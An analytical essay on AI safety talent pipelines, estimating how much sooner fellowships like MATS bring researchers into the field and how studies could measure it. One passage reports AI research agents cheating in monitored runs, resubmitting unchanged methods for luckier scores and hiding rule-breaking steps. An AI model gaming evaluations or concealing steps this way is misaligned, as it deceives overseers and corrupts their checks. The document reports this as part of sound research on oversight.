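The commenter called the level that half of newcomers will miss "intelligence escape velocity", which suggests a race more than a fixed threshold. Suppose AI reaches a beginner's level in two years and then improves three times as fast as a person learns. If Owen starts now, he has two years' experience by then and stays ahead for one more year. If he waits two years, he never gets ahead. The fellowship therefore deserves credit for all three of his useful years, as Ruth's course does for hers. If AI improved only one and a half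 times as fast as a person learns, Owen would stay ahead for four years after it reached a beginner's level.

In this race, AI eventually overtakes everyone who learns more slowly than it improves, and an earlier start only postpones this. If the commenter's half would fall behind because they learn too slowly, bringing them in sooner adds just a limited period of useful work.

Once AI reaches the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder milestone, perhaps in 2028, a newcomer will need to offer more than engineering. But reaching that milestone doesn't imply that two years of safety research would be enough.

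The evidence is mixed on whether experienced researchers will stay useful after beginners don't. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment failed mainly because they lacked good judgement, which people usually acquire by doing research, so their failure gives some support to the idea. The Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues is evidence against it for problems with good benchmarks. They compared 30 automated runs that started from their human participants' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the human ideas didn't improve the results. Someone with two or three years' experience may therefore have little to add to the agents' choice of method on such problems.

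Experience may matter more for checking the work. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 agent runs they monitored. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and some hid a step that broke the rules. Cheating is easier to catch when people have fixed benchmarks and can inspect the code. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves vaguer tasks that are hard to supervise. Even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone, it could make a convincing case that the next model is safe that contains a critical error neither people nor other AI systems notice. If this is right, people who can find such errors will be extremely valuable, but two more years may not be enough for Owen to become one of them.

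### Handing unfinished research to AI

If AI takes over research before the outcome is settled, it could also continue projects that people didn't have time to finish. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that this can make research worth doing even if people alone could not make it practical for decades. A partly developed theory gives people a direction to set for a future AI system, so they can rely less on the system's own judgement about what to study. One example is decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. Work on monitoring existing models depends less on this argument because it may be useful soon anyway.

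This changes the earlier example of the three-stage safeguard, which Owen could finish within three years only by starting now. If AI can complete the later stages, he could start two years late, finish the first stage and hand over the rest, so the fellowship adds much less. But if AI takes over the research in two years, he must start now to have anything to hand over, and without the fellowship nobody would have developed the idea.

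An unfinished project keeps its value only if someone chooses to continue it. One commenter on the article thought this would depend on the leaders of AI companies, so researchers should make their work credible to them. Another replied that researchers outside the companies can direct publicly available models, as they already do. Others doubted that this would last, since companies may keep most of their computing power for their own research or stop selling access to their best models. The first commenter also expected companies to hire human experts to supervise large numbers of agents, and thought people without recognised credentials or good relations with the companies would be less likely to get these jobs. This could be a reason for Owen to finish his doctorate.

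A more sceptical commenter guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful. On that estimate, two extra years of theory would count as only 0.2 years of research. The commenter mainly objected that theory takes time away from work on existing AI systems or on policy. They also worried that a mistaken theory could send future AI researchers in the wrong direction.

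Human ideas didn't help AI in the Anthropic study, which was a small test. But the participants spent at most eight hours on each idea, and the agents could check their progress against benchmarks. Several years of human work on a problem without benchmarks might help much more, because AI would have no simple score to guide it. It would also be harder to tell whether AI had continued the work correctly.

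One commenter therefore recommended working first on finding out whether an approach can work and how to verify it, so that people can safely hand it over to AI. Another suggested delaying engineering-heavy projects until AI can do the engineering with much less human effort. If Owen spends his two extra years developing a good test for a dangerous behaviour that nobody can yet measure, agents like those at Anthropic could use it as soon as it is ready. The field would gain much less if he spent them writing software that an agent could produce in a week in 2029.

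## How soon newcomers become useful, and when to train longer

Researchers who start earlier can end up less skilled, because they leave a degree or a job before they have learned all they could from it. If finishing his doctorate would make Owen 25% more productive, interrupting it for the fellowship has no net benefit when the cut-off is ten years away. For other recruits too, whether to start early depends on how much time is left and what they would learn at work anyway.

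### When more training pays

Suppose Lena has just finished a master's degree. She could start safety research now at 0.7 of an experienced researcher's output, or train for three more years and then work at full output. If the cut-off is T years away, starting now gives 0.7T research years and training first gives T − 3. The two are equal when

0.7T = T − 3, so T = 10.

If the cut-off is 5 years away, starting now gives 3.5 research years and training first gives 2. If it is 20 years away, starting now gives 14 and training first gives 17. In general, if g years of training raise yearly output from a to b, training pays off only if the cut-off is more than g × b/(b − a) years away. For three years of training, that is 30 years if output rises from 0.9 to 1, but only a little over four if it rises from 0.3 to 1. A complete beginner may therefore do well to train first even on fairly short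 timelines.

This calculation assumes that Lena stays at 0.7 for her whole career if she starts now, although people learn on the job. By the time she would have finished training, she will have done 2.1 years' worth of research. If she trained first, she would then make up 0.3 of a year's research each year, so she would need another seven years to catch up. If she can reach full output at work within ten years of today, training first never overtakes starting now, however distant the cut-off. Long training is worthwhile only if it teaches something she wouldn't learn at work for many years.

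In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Adam Gleave argues that a doctorate is a good way to learn to develop and judge research ideas, which people need in order to lead research, and that independent research or an engineering job usually teaches this much less well. He doesn't recommend a doctorate for most roles. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who quit one in Germany, accepts that the freedom to try ideas and watch them fail builds good judgement. But it describes students waiting months to learn whether a project has worked and perhaps seeing their supervisor once a week, and it puts the length of a doctorate at three to seven years. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a strong software engineer could apply now for a job contributing to experiments, while someone who could get into a top-ten machine learning doctorate would be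 on track to lead research.

Doctoral students also produce research. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023), by a career adviser at 80,000 Hours, compares a doctorate to an entry-level research job, although American students often spend the first year or two taking classes. If Lena's research during her training is worth 0.3 a year, the break-even falls from ten years to seven.

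Displacement could lower the break-even further. A doctoral student may take a place from someone with no interest in AI safety, as the essay against doctorates concedes, whereas a safety organisation would otherwise have hired someone else in the field. Suppose half of what Lena does in any job would have happened without her, but none of her doctoral research would. The break-even is then only four years. All these numbers are invented, but they show how sensitive the ten-year threshold is to the assumptions.

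### When the cut-off date is uncertain

Suppose Lena thinks there is a 60% chance that the cut-off is 5 years away and a 40% chance that it is 25 years away. On the original figures, starting now gives an expected 9.1 research years and training first gives 10. Training first is better even though the cut-off will probably come in five years, because it gains 4.5 research years in the long case and loses only 1.5 in the short one. If the chance of the cut-off arriving is the same each year, training first is better when that chance is below about 11%, which puts the median arrival date more than about six years away. Someone who compared their median date with the ten-year threshold would therefore often start too soon.

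However, a research year may be worth more when fewer remain. In Lena's case, starting now is better if a research year does more than twice as much good in the short case as in the long one. Diminishing returns could easily make the difference that large if the field grows regardless of who joins it.

Lawsen did a similar calculation with a 2023 Metaculus forecast, which gave a 9% chance that AGI had already arrived by the forecast's definition and a 41% chance that it was more than six years away. Someone who delayed their career by six years would keep 41/91, or 45%, of its value, so the delay would have to slightly more than double their impact to make up for the lost time. This holds for a constant hazard, like the earlier rule for Owen's share of Ruth's total, but someone who knew the date would lose more. Lawsen considered personal fit much more important than timelines in deciding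 whether to do a doctorate.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that this understates the urgency. The AI safety community was probably growing by at least 40% a year, and he thought a year of work done immediately could be worth 3 to 10 times as much as one done ten years later. Like Ord, he noted that some work has to be done in stages. Lawsen countered with another of Ord's points, that later work can be better aimed. He added that people who can lead research become more useful as juniors who need direction arrive. A student can also drop out of a doctorate if timelines shorten, which is easier than getting into one later. But if AGI arrives during the doctorate, it is too late to switch, and Lawsen accepted that this is a reason to act as if timelines are short.

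*(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (tlevin, 2022) estimated that delaying a policy career by a year reduces its lifetime impact by 10% to 20%. It assumed that AI arrives in about 20 years and that promotions roughly triple someone's impact four times before then, so a delay removes the most productive year. Todd had earlier objected, in a comment on that article, that 20 years was most people's median estimate, so there was an even chance of having more time. He instead assumed a 5% chance of AI each year and productivity that grows by 30% a year to a peak of 100 times its initial level. A year's delay then reduces lifetime impact by 6.6%, so it is worthwhile if it makes the person about 7% more productive afterwards.

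With a yearly chance of 2% for ten years and 7% after that, Todd's figure rises to about 8%, because more of the risk falls in the person's best years. The chances he used are low compared with those implied by the shortest current forecasts. At a constant yearly chance of 18%, a year's delay has to raise later output by about 22% to break even, and at 50% it has to double later output.

### How long newcomers take

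Nobody seems to have measured how quickly recruits become useful across a representative group. In a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal says she has often seen people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of becoming engaged with AI safety. She therefore thinks most recruitment still looks very good on very short timelines, though such timelines count somewhat against working with high-school pupils. Someone replied that even pupils sometimes become useful in less than a year.

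The Center for AI Safety estimated eight years for an undergraduate, including a doctorate. Both estimates could be right, because the Center's models mainly count the work students do as qualified scientists, while Bergal counts any useful work. A recruiter who combined Bergal's delay with a qualified scientist's output would overestimate what a student can do before an early cut-off.

Bergal's article also includes short career histories, which are better evidence than general impressions because some have dates. Max Nadeau, then a student, went to a retreat in 2022 and was offered a job as a teaching assistant at a machine learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. That led to an internship at Redwood Research, which he took a semester off to do, and a job offer from Coefficient Giving by the time he graduated.

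Marius Hobbhahn took much longer. Someone gave him a book about superintelligence in 2015, and he then studied cognitive science, computer science and machine learning to prepare for safety work. He began safety research on the side in 2022, seven years after he first came across the subject. He paused his doctorate, joined MATS in early 2023 and founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, only about a year after his first safety research. Neel Nanda came across the subject at 14 and began a year of safety internships after finishing his degree in 2020. He describes the first internship as fairly useless for its direct impact, though the year convinced him that he had realistic job options.

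So the delay depends on when you start counting. A recruiter who introduces someone to the subject may wait many years for results, while a fellowship that admits the same person later may get them in months. We can't tell from the histories how often either happens, because Bergal deliberately chose people who had started relevant work within the last five years and already had results. That excludes anyone who took longer than five years to become useful, as well as everyone who gave up.

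Programmes may also shorten the time newcomers take to become useful after they enter the field. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, thinks he would probably have entered the field anyway, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner. Counting only his entry date would miss part of that gain.

### Which recruits gain most from an earlier start

The table combines these reports with rough judgements, since no study has compared the four groups directly.

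| Recruit | Delay before useful work | How much sooner a programme might bring them in | Cost of leaving their present path |
|---|---|---|---|
| School pupil | Usually years, occasionally under one | Perhaps years, mostly before they can do research | School and a degree, which most later options require |
| Undergraduate | Under a year in quick cases, about eight years through a doctorate | Three to six months, on two people's own estimates | A degree, unless they only take a break |
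| Doctoral student | Probably months, if their skills carry over | Up to the rest of the doctorate | The qualification and some research judgement |
| Mid-career professional | Months, much of it spent finding a job | Much of the job search | Salary and security, but few skills |

The two estimates for undergraduates are too few to give a typical figure. Catherine Brewer thinks friends at Oxford led her to take AI safety seriously about six months sooner, and a man named Jacob credits a retreat run by student groups with a three-month speedup.

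Some students have left university. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* describes Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023, left because she feared AGI might kill her before she graduated, and now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who helped with its AI safety club, said that if AI will automate your career by the end of the decade, each year at college takes a year off a short career. This is true only if the student could do useful work in that year. In *Fear of Super Intelligent AI Is Driving Harvard and MIT Students*, the person who shared the original Forbes report online advises against dropping out unless someone is very resilient and has a good opportunity waiting.

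Students can often start AI safety research without leaving university. *College life with short AGI timelines* is by a student who avoided nearly all time-consuming courses and spent the time on AI safety research supervised by graduate students. Like Nadeau's semester off, this lets a student do some research without giving up the degree, so it makes sense with much less confidence in short timelines than dropping out does.

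Doctoral students look like the best candidates for a programme that brings people forward. They already have research skills, and finishing their degrees could keep them out of the field for years. They can also pause their degrees, as Hobbhahn did. The case for entering early is weakest for people who want to be professors, because they need the doctorate, and for people who want certain governance roles where it adds credibility.

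Mid-career professionals have already done most of their training, so the break-even calculation rarely gives them a reason to wait, but they have difficulty getting into the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to do so. Most had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences, and at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Another organisation received 670 applications for one post, yet posts in the field often stay empty for months. The interviewees were volunteers, and candidates who found jobs quickly may have had less reason to take part.

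For this group, bringing someone forward may mean filling a vacancy sooner. If an employer would eventually hire the same person anyway, hiring them after two months instead of eight gains six months of work without displacing anyone. A course that only adds one more applicant to a pool of 670 gains much less.

*Announcing Lateral Workshop for experienced professionals* proposes a new entry route, starting with a three-day event in Berkeley in September 2026. The organisers think the field lacks people who can run organisations of more than 30 staff, are well connected in Washington or know cybersecurity. In their experience, such people usually have the skills but don't know how the field works or whom to talk to. They also have little free time and may be rejected repeatedly, because employers in a small field tend to look for the same signs of familiarity with it. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling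 organisations making AI go well* adds that managers, unlike researchers, can't easily show their judgement through published work.

A would-be researcher can move from a course to a bootcamp, a mentored project and then MATS. An experienced operations manager can take the same introductory course, but the organisers describe the next step as "get hired, somehow". Their workshop would offer conversations with people in the field, information about salaries and career-change grants, and check-ins afterwards. This is a sensible response to the barriers they describe, but most of their evidence that short events work is about students and recent graduates. Older professionals with mortgages may need a job offer more than a workshop.

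Todd is more optimistic about how long the move takes. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), he says people can get into policy and communications roles in a couple of months, even without a background in AI. Even well-prepared candidates can't always move that quickly, as the eight-month hiring process shows.

### Recruiting the young in case AI slows down

If the cut-off is three years away, most school pupils will never contribute. Some people in the field would still recruit them, because governments or companies might slow AI development. Today's pupils would then have time to contribute, and it would be valuable to have many young workers who already cared about catastrophic risks. On this view, recruiters should plan for situations in which they can still succeed, even if those aren't the most likely.

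The forecasts of the AI Futures Project assume that nobody slows development by much, so a recruiter who uses them has to add the chance of a slowdown separately. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a slowdown puts the cut-off 20 years away, and that otherwise the cut-off comes in three years. A pupil who would never have entered the field, and who now starts work in six years, adds 14 research years if development slows and none if it doesn't, for an expected 2.8. Ruth, who starts now, adds an expected 6.4. The pupil adds less than half as much, but a school programme could still compete if it cost little per person reached.

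The argument is much weaker for pupils who would have entered AI safety anyway. If a programme gets a pupil to start in six years instead of eight, it gains two research years only if there is a slowdown, which makes the expected gain 0.4 research years. Owen gains two years with or without a slowdown. The possibility of a slowdown is therefore a reason to find young people who would otherwise never work on AI safety, but only a weak reason to help others start sooner.

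This means spending now on unlikely worlds, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much good research does in each world. If nothing anyone does in three years could help, only the slowdown case matters, and Owen's gain also falls to 0.4. The pupil who would never have entered the field then looks more valuable than Owen, however unlikely the slowdown is. Forethought estimates that avoiding a takeover is more valuable in 2035 than in 2027, which modestly supports favouring longer timelines, but diminishing returns are a reason against doing so.

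Recruiters could also wait. If AI development slows in 2028, they can approach that year's pupils and lose only a couple of years out of twenty. Recruiting before a slowdown makes most sense where programmes take a long time to build, or where today's students can help cause the slowdown. Pupils are unlikely to do that in time, whereas an experienced policy official might.

### Planning for several possible dates

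*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* offers newcomers a way to make the decision themselves. They write down how likely they think AGI is to arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042, what they would do if they were certain of each date, and how much good each plan would do. They then choose the plan with the greatest impact, weighted by probability. The advice responds to people who adopt short timelines and drop everything to work on urgent projects, even though many lack the experience to add much.

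One reader, who thought AGI would most likely come within five years, objected that these dates would mislead others who shared that view. The reply was that people can choose their own dates, which anyone using the exercise should do now that 2027 is only weeks away.

The exercise works best if people judge every plan against every date. The table does this for Lena, using illustrative cut-off dates and probabilities.

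| Years to cut-off | Probability | Research years if she starts now | Research years if she trains first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 1.4 | 0 |
| 8 | 35% | 5.6 | 5 |
| 20 | 20% | 14 | 17 |
| Expected total | | 5.39 | 5.15 |

If Lena counted each plan only in the cases it suits best, training would look better. It would score 3.4 (20% of 17), while starting now would score only 2.6 from the two shorter cases. But she would be leaving out the 2.8 expected research years that starting now gives her in the longest case. The advice itself suggests blending plans, for example by choosing an urgent project that also builds skills for later.

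Readers also suggested that people who say they would have no impact on short timelines may be thinking only of research and overlooking governance or public communication. They added that a plan can be worth following for what someone learns from it. In six months at a research job, Lena would learn whether she is good at it, which could matter more than the small difference between her totals.

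Todd likewise tells Qureshi that not everyone has to bet on the shortest timeline, because a new graduate and a senior government official have very different influence today. He suggested in his 2023 exchange with Lawsen that if short, medium and long timelines were equally likely, the community might put about 70% of its effort into the short ones and 15% into each of the others. Owen and an experienced official would mostly belong in the group focused on short timelines. A first-year undergraduate who can't yet do useful research would usually be better placed in the group focused on medium or long ones.

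## Evidence on how much sooner people enter

Owen's two-year speed-up is invented, as are nearly all the other speed-ups in the calculations above. A funder deciding whether to pay for a fellowship like his would want to know how much sooner it actually brings people into the field. Almost all the public evidence on this comes from asking participants what they think would have happened without the program.

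### What participants report

The most direct figures come from a 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its first four cohorts. The survey received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 10% said MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

The survey also found that 78% thought a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, so some people must have given more than one of these answers. Only 68% of respondents had published any alignment research, so all these percentages probably refer to that group, which would make the 10% about five people and the 14% about seven. If the five gained nine months each and the seven gained three and a half, the average author published about six weeks sooner.

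Publishing sooner also doesn't necessarily mean entering sooner, because a good mentor can speed up the first paper of someone who would have joined the field at the same time anyway. The most common kind of publication in the survey was a post on LessWrong, an online forum, and a post takes much less time than a conference paper.

Some alumni found it hard to say whether MATS had made their work happen sooner or made it happen at all. One, who had organised two conferences, ticked three answers about MATS's influence: probably no version would have happened otherwise, it sped them up by less than six months, and it sped them up by more than six months. The answers may refer to different conferences. But another respondent, who had interested people at their university in alignment research, chose both "possibly no version" and a speed-up of more than six months. Someone could honestly give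 both answers if, like Nadia, they might otherwise have entered later or not at all.

One respondent would have preferred to attend a year later, after studying more machine learning elsewhere. Another said the experience had slowed their interest and involvement in the field. About 85 alumni did not reply, and those who had a poor experience may have been less likely to respond.

When its winter 2023–24 fellows arrived, MATS asked what they would most likely have done that winter if MATS didn't exist. Of the 63 fellows, 24% said they would have done alignment research on their own and 13% said they would have done it with a mentor. Another 21% said they would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% said they would have taken classes.

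More than a third therefore expected to do alignment research that winter anyway. MATS may have made them better at it or helped them find a job sooner, but it didn't introduce them to the work. For the others, one winter is too short to show how much sooner they entered the field. An engineer who would have stayed at a technology company until March might have joined a safety team in April, or might never have joined one.

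The evaluator who debated with Kidd points out that 30% of alumni in the 2024 survey would still have taken part without any stipend, and thinks people that motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. That is plausible but far from certain. When MATS asked some alumni in an earlier survey why they would have accepted so little, they mentioned savings, jobs to return to, and the free housing, food and office space. Being able to afford two months of unpaid work doesn't mean someone knows how to get a mentor's attention.

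### Influences and personal accounts

Coefficient Giving's survey of people in the field has a larger sample, but it can't distinguish people who entered sooner from those who would not otherwise have entered either. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, the funder asked 329 people in 2023 to list the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. Sixty percent listed a programme or organisation that it was funding. University groups were listed most often, by 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours, by 20%. Only six people named MATS, which was still small.

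Coefficient Giving found respondents partly through the organisations whose influence it wanted to measure. Because it also ran the survey, respondents may have thought first of projects it funded. It tries to correct for both effects when it uses the data. A harder problem is that it surveyed only people who already worked in the field or seemed likely to. This left out everyone who joined a university group and then did something else, so the results can't be used to estimate how much joining a group changes a person's chances of entering the field.

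Personal accounts describe how a speed-up happens better than they measure it. Catherine Brewer's six months, for example, refer only to when she began taking AI safety seriously, which led her to a summer fellowship. She doesn't estimate when she would otherwise have started work. Julian Hazell doesn't say how much sooner his grant and fellowship made him useful. Max Nadeau credits one workshop with "a major acceleration" to his career, and says that what he would most likely have missed otherwise was meeting Harvard's AI safety community.

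Other accounts concern organisations or research programmes. Jesse Hoogland thinks that something like his agenda at Timaeus, which studies how models develop during training, would probably have existed anyway, but more than a year later. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. These effects could be worth far more than one person's earlier start, since a new organisation employs other people. But Kidd chose both as examples of MATS's success, so a funder can't use them to estimate how often such effects occur.

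### A course that tried to separate the two groups

The organisers of a 2022 course on AI alignment came closer to separating Ruths from Owens. They accepted 342 of 450 applicants, at a cost of £440 each. They estimated from the application forms that 18 participants already worked on AI safety. In early 2024 they looked up what all the participants were doing, sent out a survey, and counted 123 working on AI safety roughly full time, an increase of 105.

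Of the 105, 20 had shown no interest in an AI safety career on their application forms. The organisers believe most of these 20 would not have been working in the field in 2024 without the course. The other 85 had already wanted to enter the field and had tentative plans. The organisers say the course helped these 85 find good roles sooner, but they don't say how much sooner.

Suppose that none of the 20 would have entered without the course, that the other 85 all would have, and that everyone has five years before the cut-off. The 20 added researchers would supply 100 research years. The 85 earlier entrants would supply the same number if the course brought them forward by 14 months on average. If the cut-off were 20 years away, the 20 would supply 400 research years, and the course would have to bring the 85 forward by more than four and a half years on average to match that.

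The division into 20 and 85 is less certain than it looks. Interest in AI grew quickly after 2022, so some people with no plans that January would surely have made some later. Someone who wouldn't have entered by 2024 might still have entered in 2025, in which case their entry was only brought forward. Some of the 85 may also have had tentative plans that they would not have carried out.

Jamie Bernardi, one of the organisers, later wrote that because people take a course when they are already interested in its subject, "you'll never know the counterfactual". This seems too pessimistic, because in 2024 the organisers could also have looked up the 108 applicants they had not accepted. If many of them had entered the field too, the course would deserve less credit.

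A newer analysis of MATS alumni doesn't report how soon they entered AI safety. The unsigned analysis, posted online in May 2026, uses a 2025 survey of 123 alumni and covers their employers, publications and funding. It also needs to be read carefully, because its summary ranks professional connections and a stronger CV above new skills as benefits of the programme, while its table puts skills first, with 32 mentions against 30 for a stronger CV and 24 for connections.

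### The missing comparison groups

The evaluator's 2026 audit covered 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had decided how to measure success before a cohort began. The evaluator estimates that at least $70 million has gone into such programmes.

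The evaluator used AI to find the figures and then checked each one against the programmes' own pages. The audit covers only what programmes publish, so it may miss private evidence. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail several times without releasing the results. Those investigations may justify Coefficient Giving's own confidence in MATS, but they don't help other donors or applicants.

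The audit prompted ML4Good, which was not among the 17, to publish an impact assessment. ML4Good runs eight-day residential bootcamps. It chose its measures before surveying alumni, estimated results for those who didn't reply, and included all its costs. The assessment still had no comparison group, but ML4Good intends to include one for its next cohort.

*Where do AI safety fellows go?*, which examines more than 600 fellows' careers, calls the proportion who would have entered AI safety without a given fellowship "the Golden Egg". It says that several fellowship leaders have asked for such figures.

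One reader proposed an experiment in which MATS would choose by lottery among its best applicants for a single round and compare the winners with the losers. Kidd had several objections. Given his short timelines, he was unwilling to weaken even one cohort. MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and good mentors are scarcer than good fellows. Giving mentors fellows they hadn't chosen could waste their time or lead them to leave. The programme's most important results, such as new organisations, also usually take six to 18 months to appear after the fellowship.

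These are good reasons to be cautious about a lottery, although the last one is weaker than it seems. The reader who proposed it thought researchers should follow people for three to five years, which would be too slow for someone who expects AGI in 2028. But the evaluator proposed studying past applicants, whom MATS has already accepted or rejected. No mentor would have to take anyone they didn't want, and several years have already passed for the early cohorts.

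Kidd also doubts that a general evaluator would know enough about AI safety to judge a programme's effect, since even experts disagree about which research reduces the risk. He is probably right that such an evaluator couldn't judge a programme's ultimate value, but recording the month someone started work doesn't require that expertise. Kidd has suggested building a database that tracks the careers of everyone in the field, which would supply much of the information needed.

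### What entry curves would show

A study of how much sooner people enter would compare people a programme accepted with people it narrowly rejected, plotting the share of each group working in AI safety in every month after the decision. If the programme only makes people enter sooner, the accepted group's share rises first and the rejected group's later catches up. If it adds people who would never have entered, the gap between the groups persists.

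The table gives an invented example. Programmes A and B each accept 100 people, who are compared with 100 people the same programme narrowly rejected. The figures are the average number working in AI safety during each year.

| Year after the decision | Accepted by either programme | Rejected by A | Rejected by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 70 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 75 | 65 | 50 |
| 4 | 75 | 75 | 50 |
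| 5 | 75 | 75 | 50 |
| Research years in five years | 345 | 280 | 215 |

The area between the two curves is the number of research years gained. Programme A gains 65 research years, because the gap between its curves is 30, 25 and 10 people in the first three years. The curves have met by the fourth year, so the programme's effect was to make 75 people enter sooner, by about ten months on average. Programme B gains 130 research years in five years, and 25 more every year after that if nobody leaves, because it has added 25 people. Its gap was 30 in the first year, which suggests that it also made a few others enter sooner.

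In the second year, both programmes have a gap of 25 people. The evaluator suggested using full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the decision as the main outcome, but a study that measured only at that point would find no difference between A and B. Its results could suggest that a programme like A had added 25 researchers when it had added none. In a reply to Kidd, the evaluator proposed comparing how long people take to find their first role, which avoids this mistake if the study follows them for long enough.

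In symbols, if *A(t)* and *R(t)* are the shares of accepted and rejected applicants working in the field t years after the decision, then for each person accepted:

research years gained = ∫₀ᵀ [A(t) − R(t)] dt

where T is the number of years to the cut-off. The quantity 1 − R(t) is an estimate of N(t), the probability that someone would not yet have entered without the programme. In the earlier calculations for Owen and Nadia, N(t) had to be made up.

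If the cut-off comes after two years, programmes A and B each gain 55 research years. If it comes after ten, A gains 65 and B gains 255. When the cut-off date is unknown, each year's gap is weighted by the probability that the cut-off hasn't happened yet. Raising the yearly hazard from 0.05 to 0.2 lowers A's expected gain from 61 research years to 52, and B's from 505 to 130. Funders who disagree about timelines could therefore still value A similarly.

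Researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as entering the field. In the 2024 MATS survey, 49% of alumni had jobs or internships in alignment and another 29% did alignment research independently, so counting independent researchers raises the share in the field to 78%. If the fellowship counts as entry, every accepted applicant enters on the first day, which guarantees a gap between accepted and rejected applicants even if the fellowship changes nothing afterwards.

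The curves should also fall when people leave, because a plot of everyone who has *ever* entered would not show early exits. If fellows start two years sooner and stop two years sooner, the rejected group's curve will eventually rise above theirs, and the area between the curves after they cross will cancel out the area before.

MATS ran its first cohort in the winter of 2021–22, so its applicants could already provide almost five years of data. But the field was smaller then, with fewer jobs and fellowships. Rejected applicants in 2026 have more alternatives, which could help them catch up with accepted ones sooner, though they also face more competition, which could slow them down. Data from several cohorts would show whether the gap between the two groups is growing or shrinking.

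Programmes could learn more from self-reports, with little extra work, by asking every applicant, before deciding whom to accept, when they would expect to enter the field if rejected. They could then check these forecasts against the later careers of the applicants they rejected. If those applicants usually predicted two years but took four, researchers could correct the forecasts of those who got in.

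### Choosing people to compare

Accepted applicants are more able on average than rejected ones, so simply comparing the two groups would overstate the programme's effect. *Regression discontinuity* avoids much of this problem by comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff, where acceptance is largely luck. Researchers have used the method to study early-career grants and a start-up accelerator.

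There is some evidence that selection in AI safety is imprecise enough for this to work. When a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior AI safety researchers, the average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. One of the two who did best had at first seemed below average. In the unsigned analysis of MATS, the information in people's applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three cohorts. A programming test predicted who would get in but not how well they did.

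The MATS figures cover only people accepted through a selective application process. Applications might predict much more if the comparison included everyone who applied. This limitation matters less near the acceptance cutoff, where accepted and rejected applicants have similar records.

The line between accepted and unaccepted applicants is hard to find. According to the same analysis, MATS scored about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 round. The top 600 or so could then apply to individual mentors, who ranked their own applicants. MATS made about 120 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list. Applicants just inside the top 600 almost never made it onto a mentor's ranked list, so comparing number 590 with number 610 would not measure the fellowship's effect. Researchers would have to compare the last applicants each mentor accepted with the first ones that mentor did not accept. The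 waiting list is a good place to find these applicants, provided the study accounts for those who got a place when someone else declined.

People on either side of a programme's acceptance line can be compared if they are nearly alike, whether or not the line is arbitrary. One ML4Good worker objected that it isn't arbitrary, because a programme may accept everyone who reaches a fixed standard, however many that is. But the same worker expects little difference between the 15th and 16th candidates.

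#### Small samples

A single cohort may be too small to detect a difference. If the true shares are those in the second year of the example, 70% of accepted applicants and 45% of rejected ones, a study would need about 57 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the 10-point gap in programme A's third year would require about 325 per group. A full discontinuity analysis needs more people because it also has to estimate how outcomes change with applicants' scores.

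The audit lists cohorts of 12 to 16 people for LASR Labs and 30 for ARENA, two other training programmes. With 15 people in each group, a measured gap of 25 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 34 points either way. That result would be consistent with a very large benefit or with none, so it wouldn't be evidence that the programme doesn't work.

Pooling cohorts would make the estimate more precise. ML4Good usually interviews about 40 people for each bootcamp and accepts around 20, and it runs about 12 bootcamps a year. One year's applicants would therefore provide up to 240 accepted and 240 rejected interviewees, enough to measure a 10-point gap to within about eight points. Pooling several organisations would give an even larger sample, but it would show only their average result, and a funder may want to know which of them to support.

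#### Applicants who go elsewhere

Many rejected applicants find another programme. Leaf, which runs a programme for students, referred 43 of its graduates to a research course run by Non-Trivial. Non-Trivial had previously rejected 23 of them but accepted them after they did well at Leaf. In the dataset of more than 600 fellows, 21.5% had taken part in at least one other fellowship. One winter 2023–24 MATS fellow said that without MATS, they would have gone to the Astra Fellowship.

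If MATS brought people's entry forward by two years, and half of those it rejected immediately joined another fellowship with the same effect, the study would find an average speed-up of one year. This is the right figure for a funder deciding whether to pay for another place at MATS, because the applicant would have had those alternatives. But it understates the combined effect of fellowships. If every programme had an equally good substitute, each would appear to have no effect, although closing them all would delay their participants' entry by two years.

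It would be better for researchers to keep people who attended other programmes in the comparison group and record which ones they attended. Dropping them would leave only people who gave up or were rejected by every programme, so the comparison would overstate the effect of MATS.

Some rejected applicants also reapply to the same programme. Someone whom MATS rejects in winter and accepts in summer has lost only half a year, and should stay in the rejected group for the winter comparison. According to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, a page of the unsigned analysis, MATS asks on its application form whether someone has applied before but not when. A researcher would have to match names across cohorts to find out.

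#### The strongest applicants

The near-miss comparison measures the effect on people close to the admission cutoff, who may not be the people who matter most. The ML4Good worker thinks the best three participants out of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Comparing the 15th and 16th candidates might therefore show no benefit even if the bootcamp did a lot of good by helping the top three enter the field sooner.

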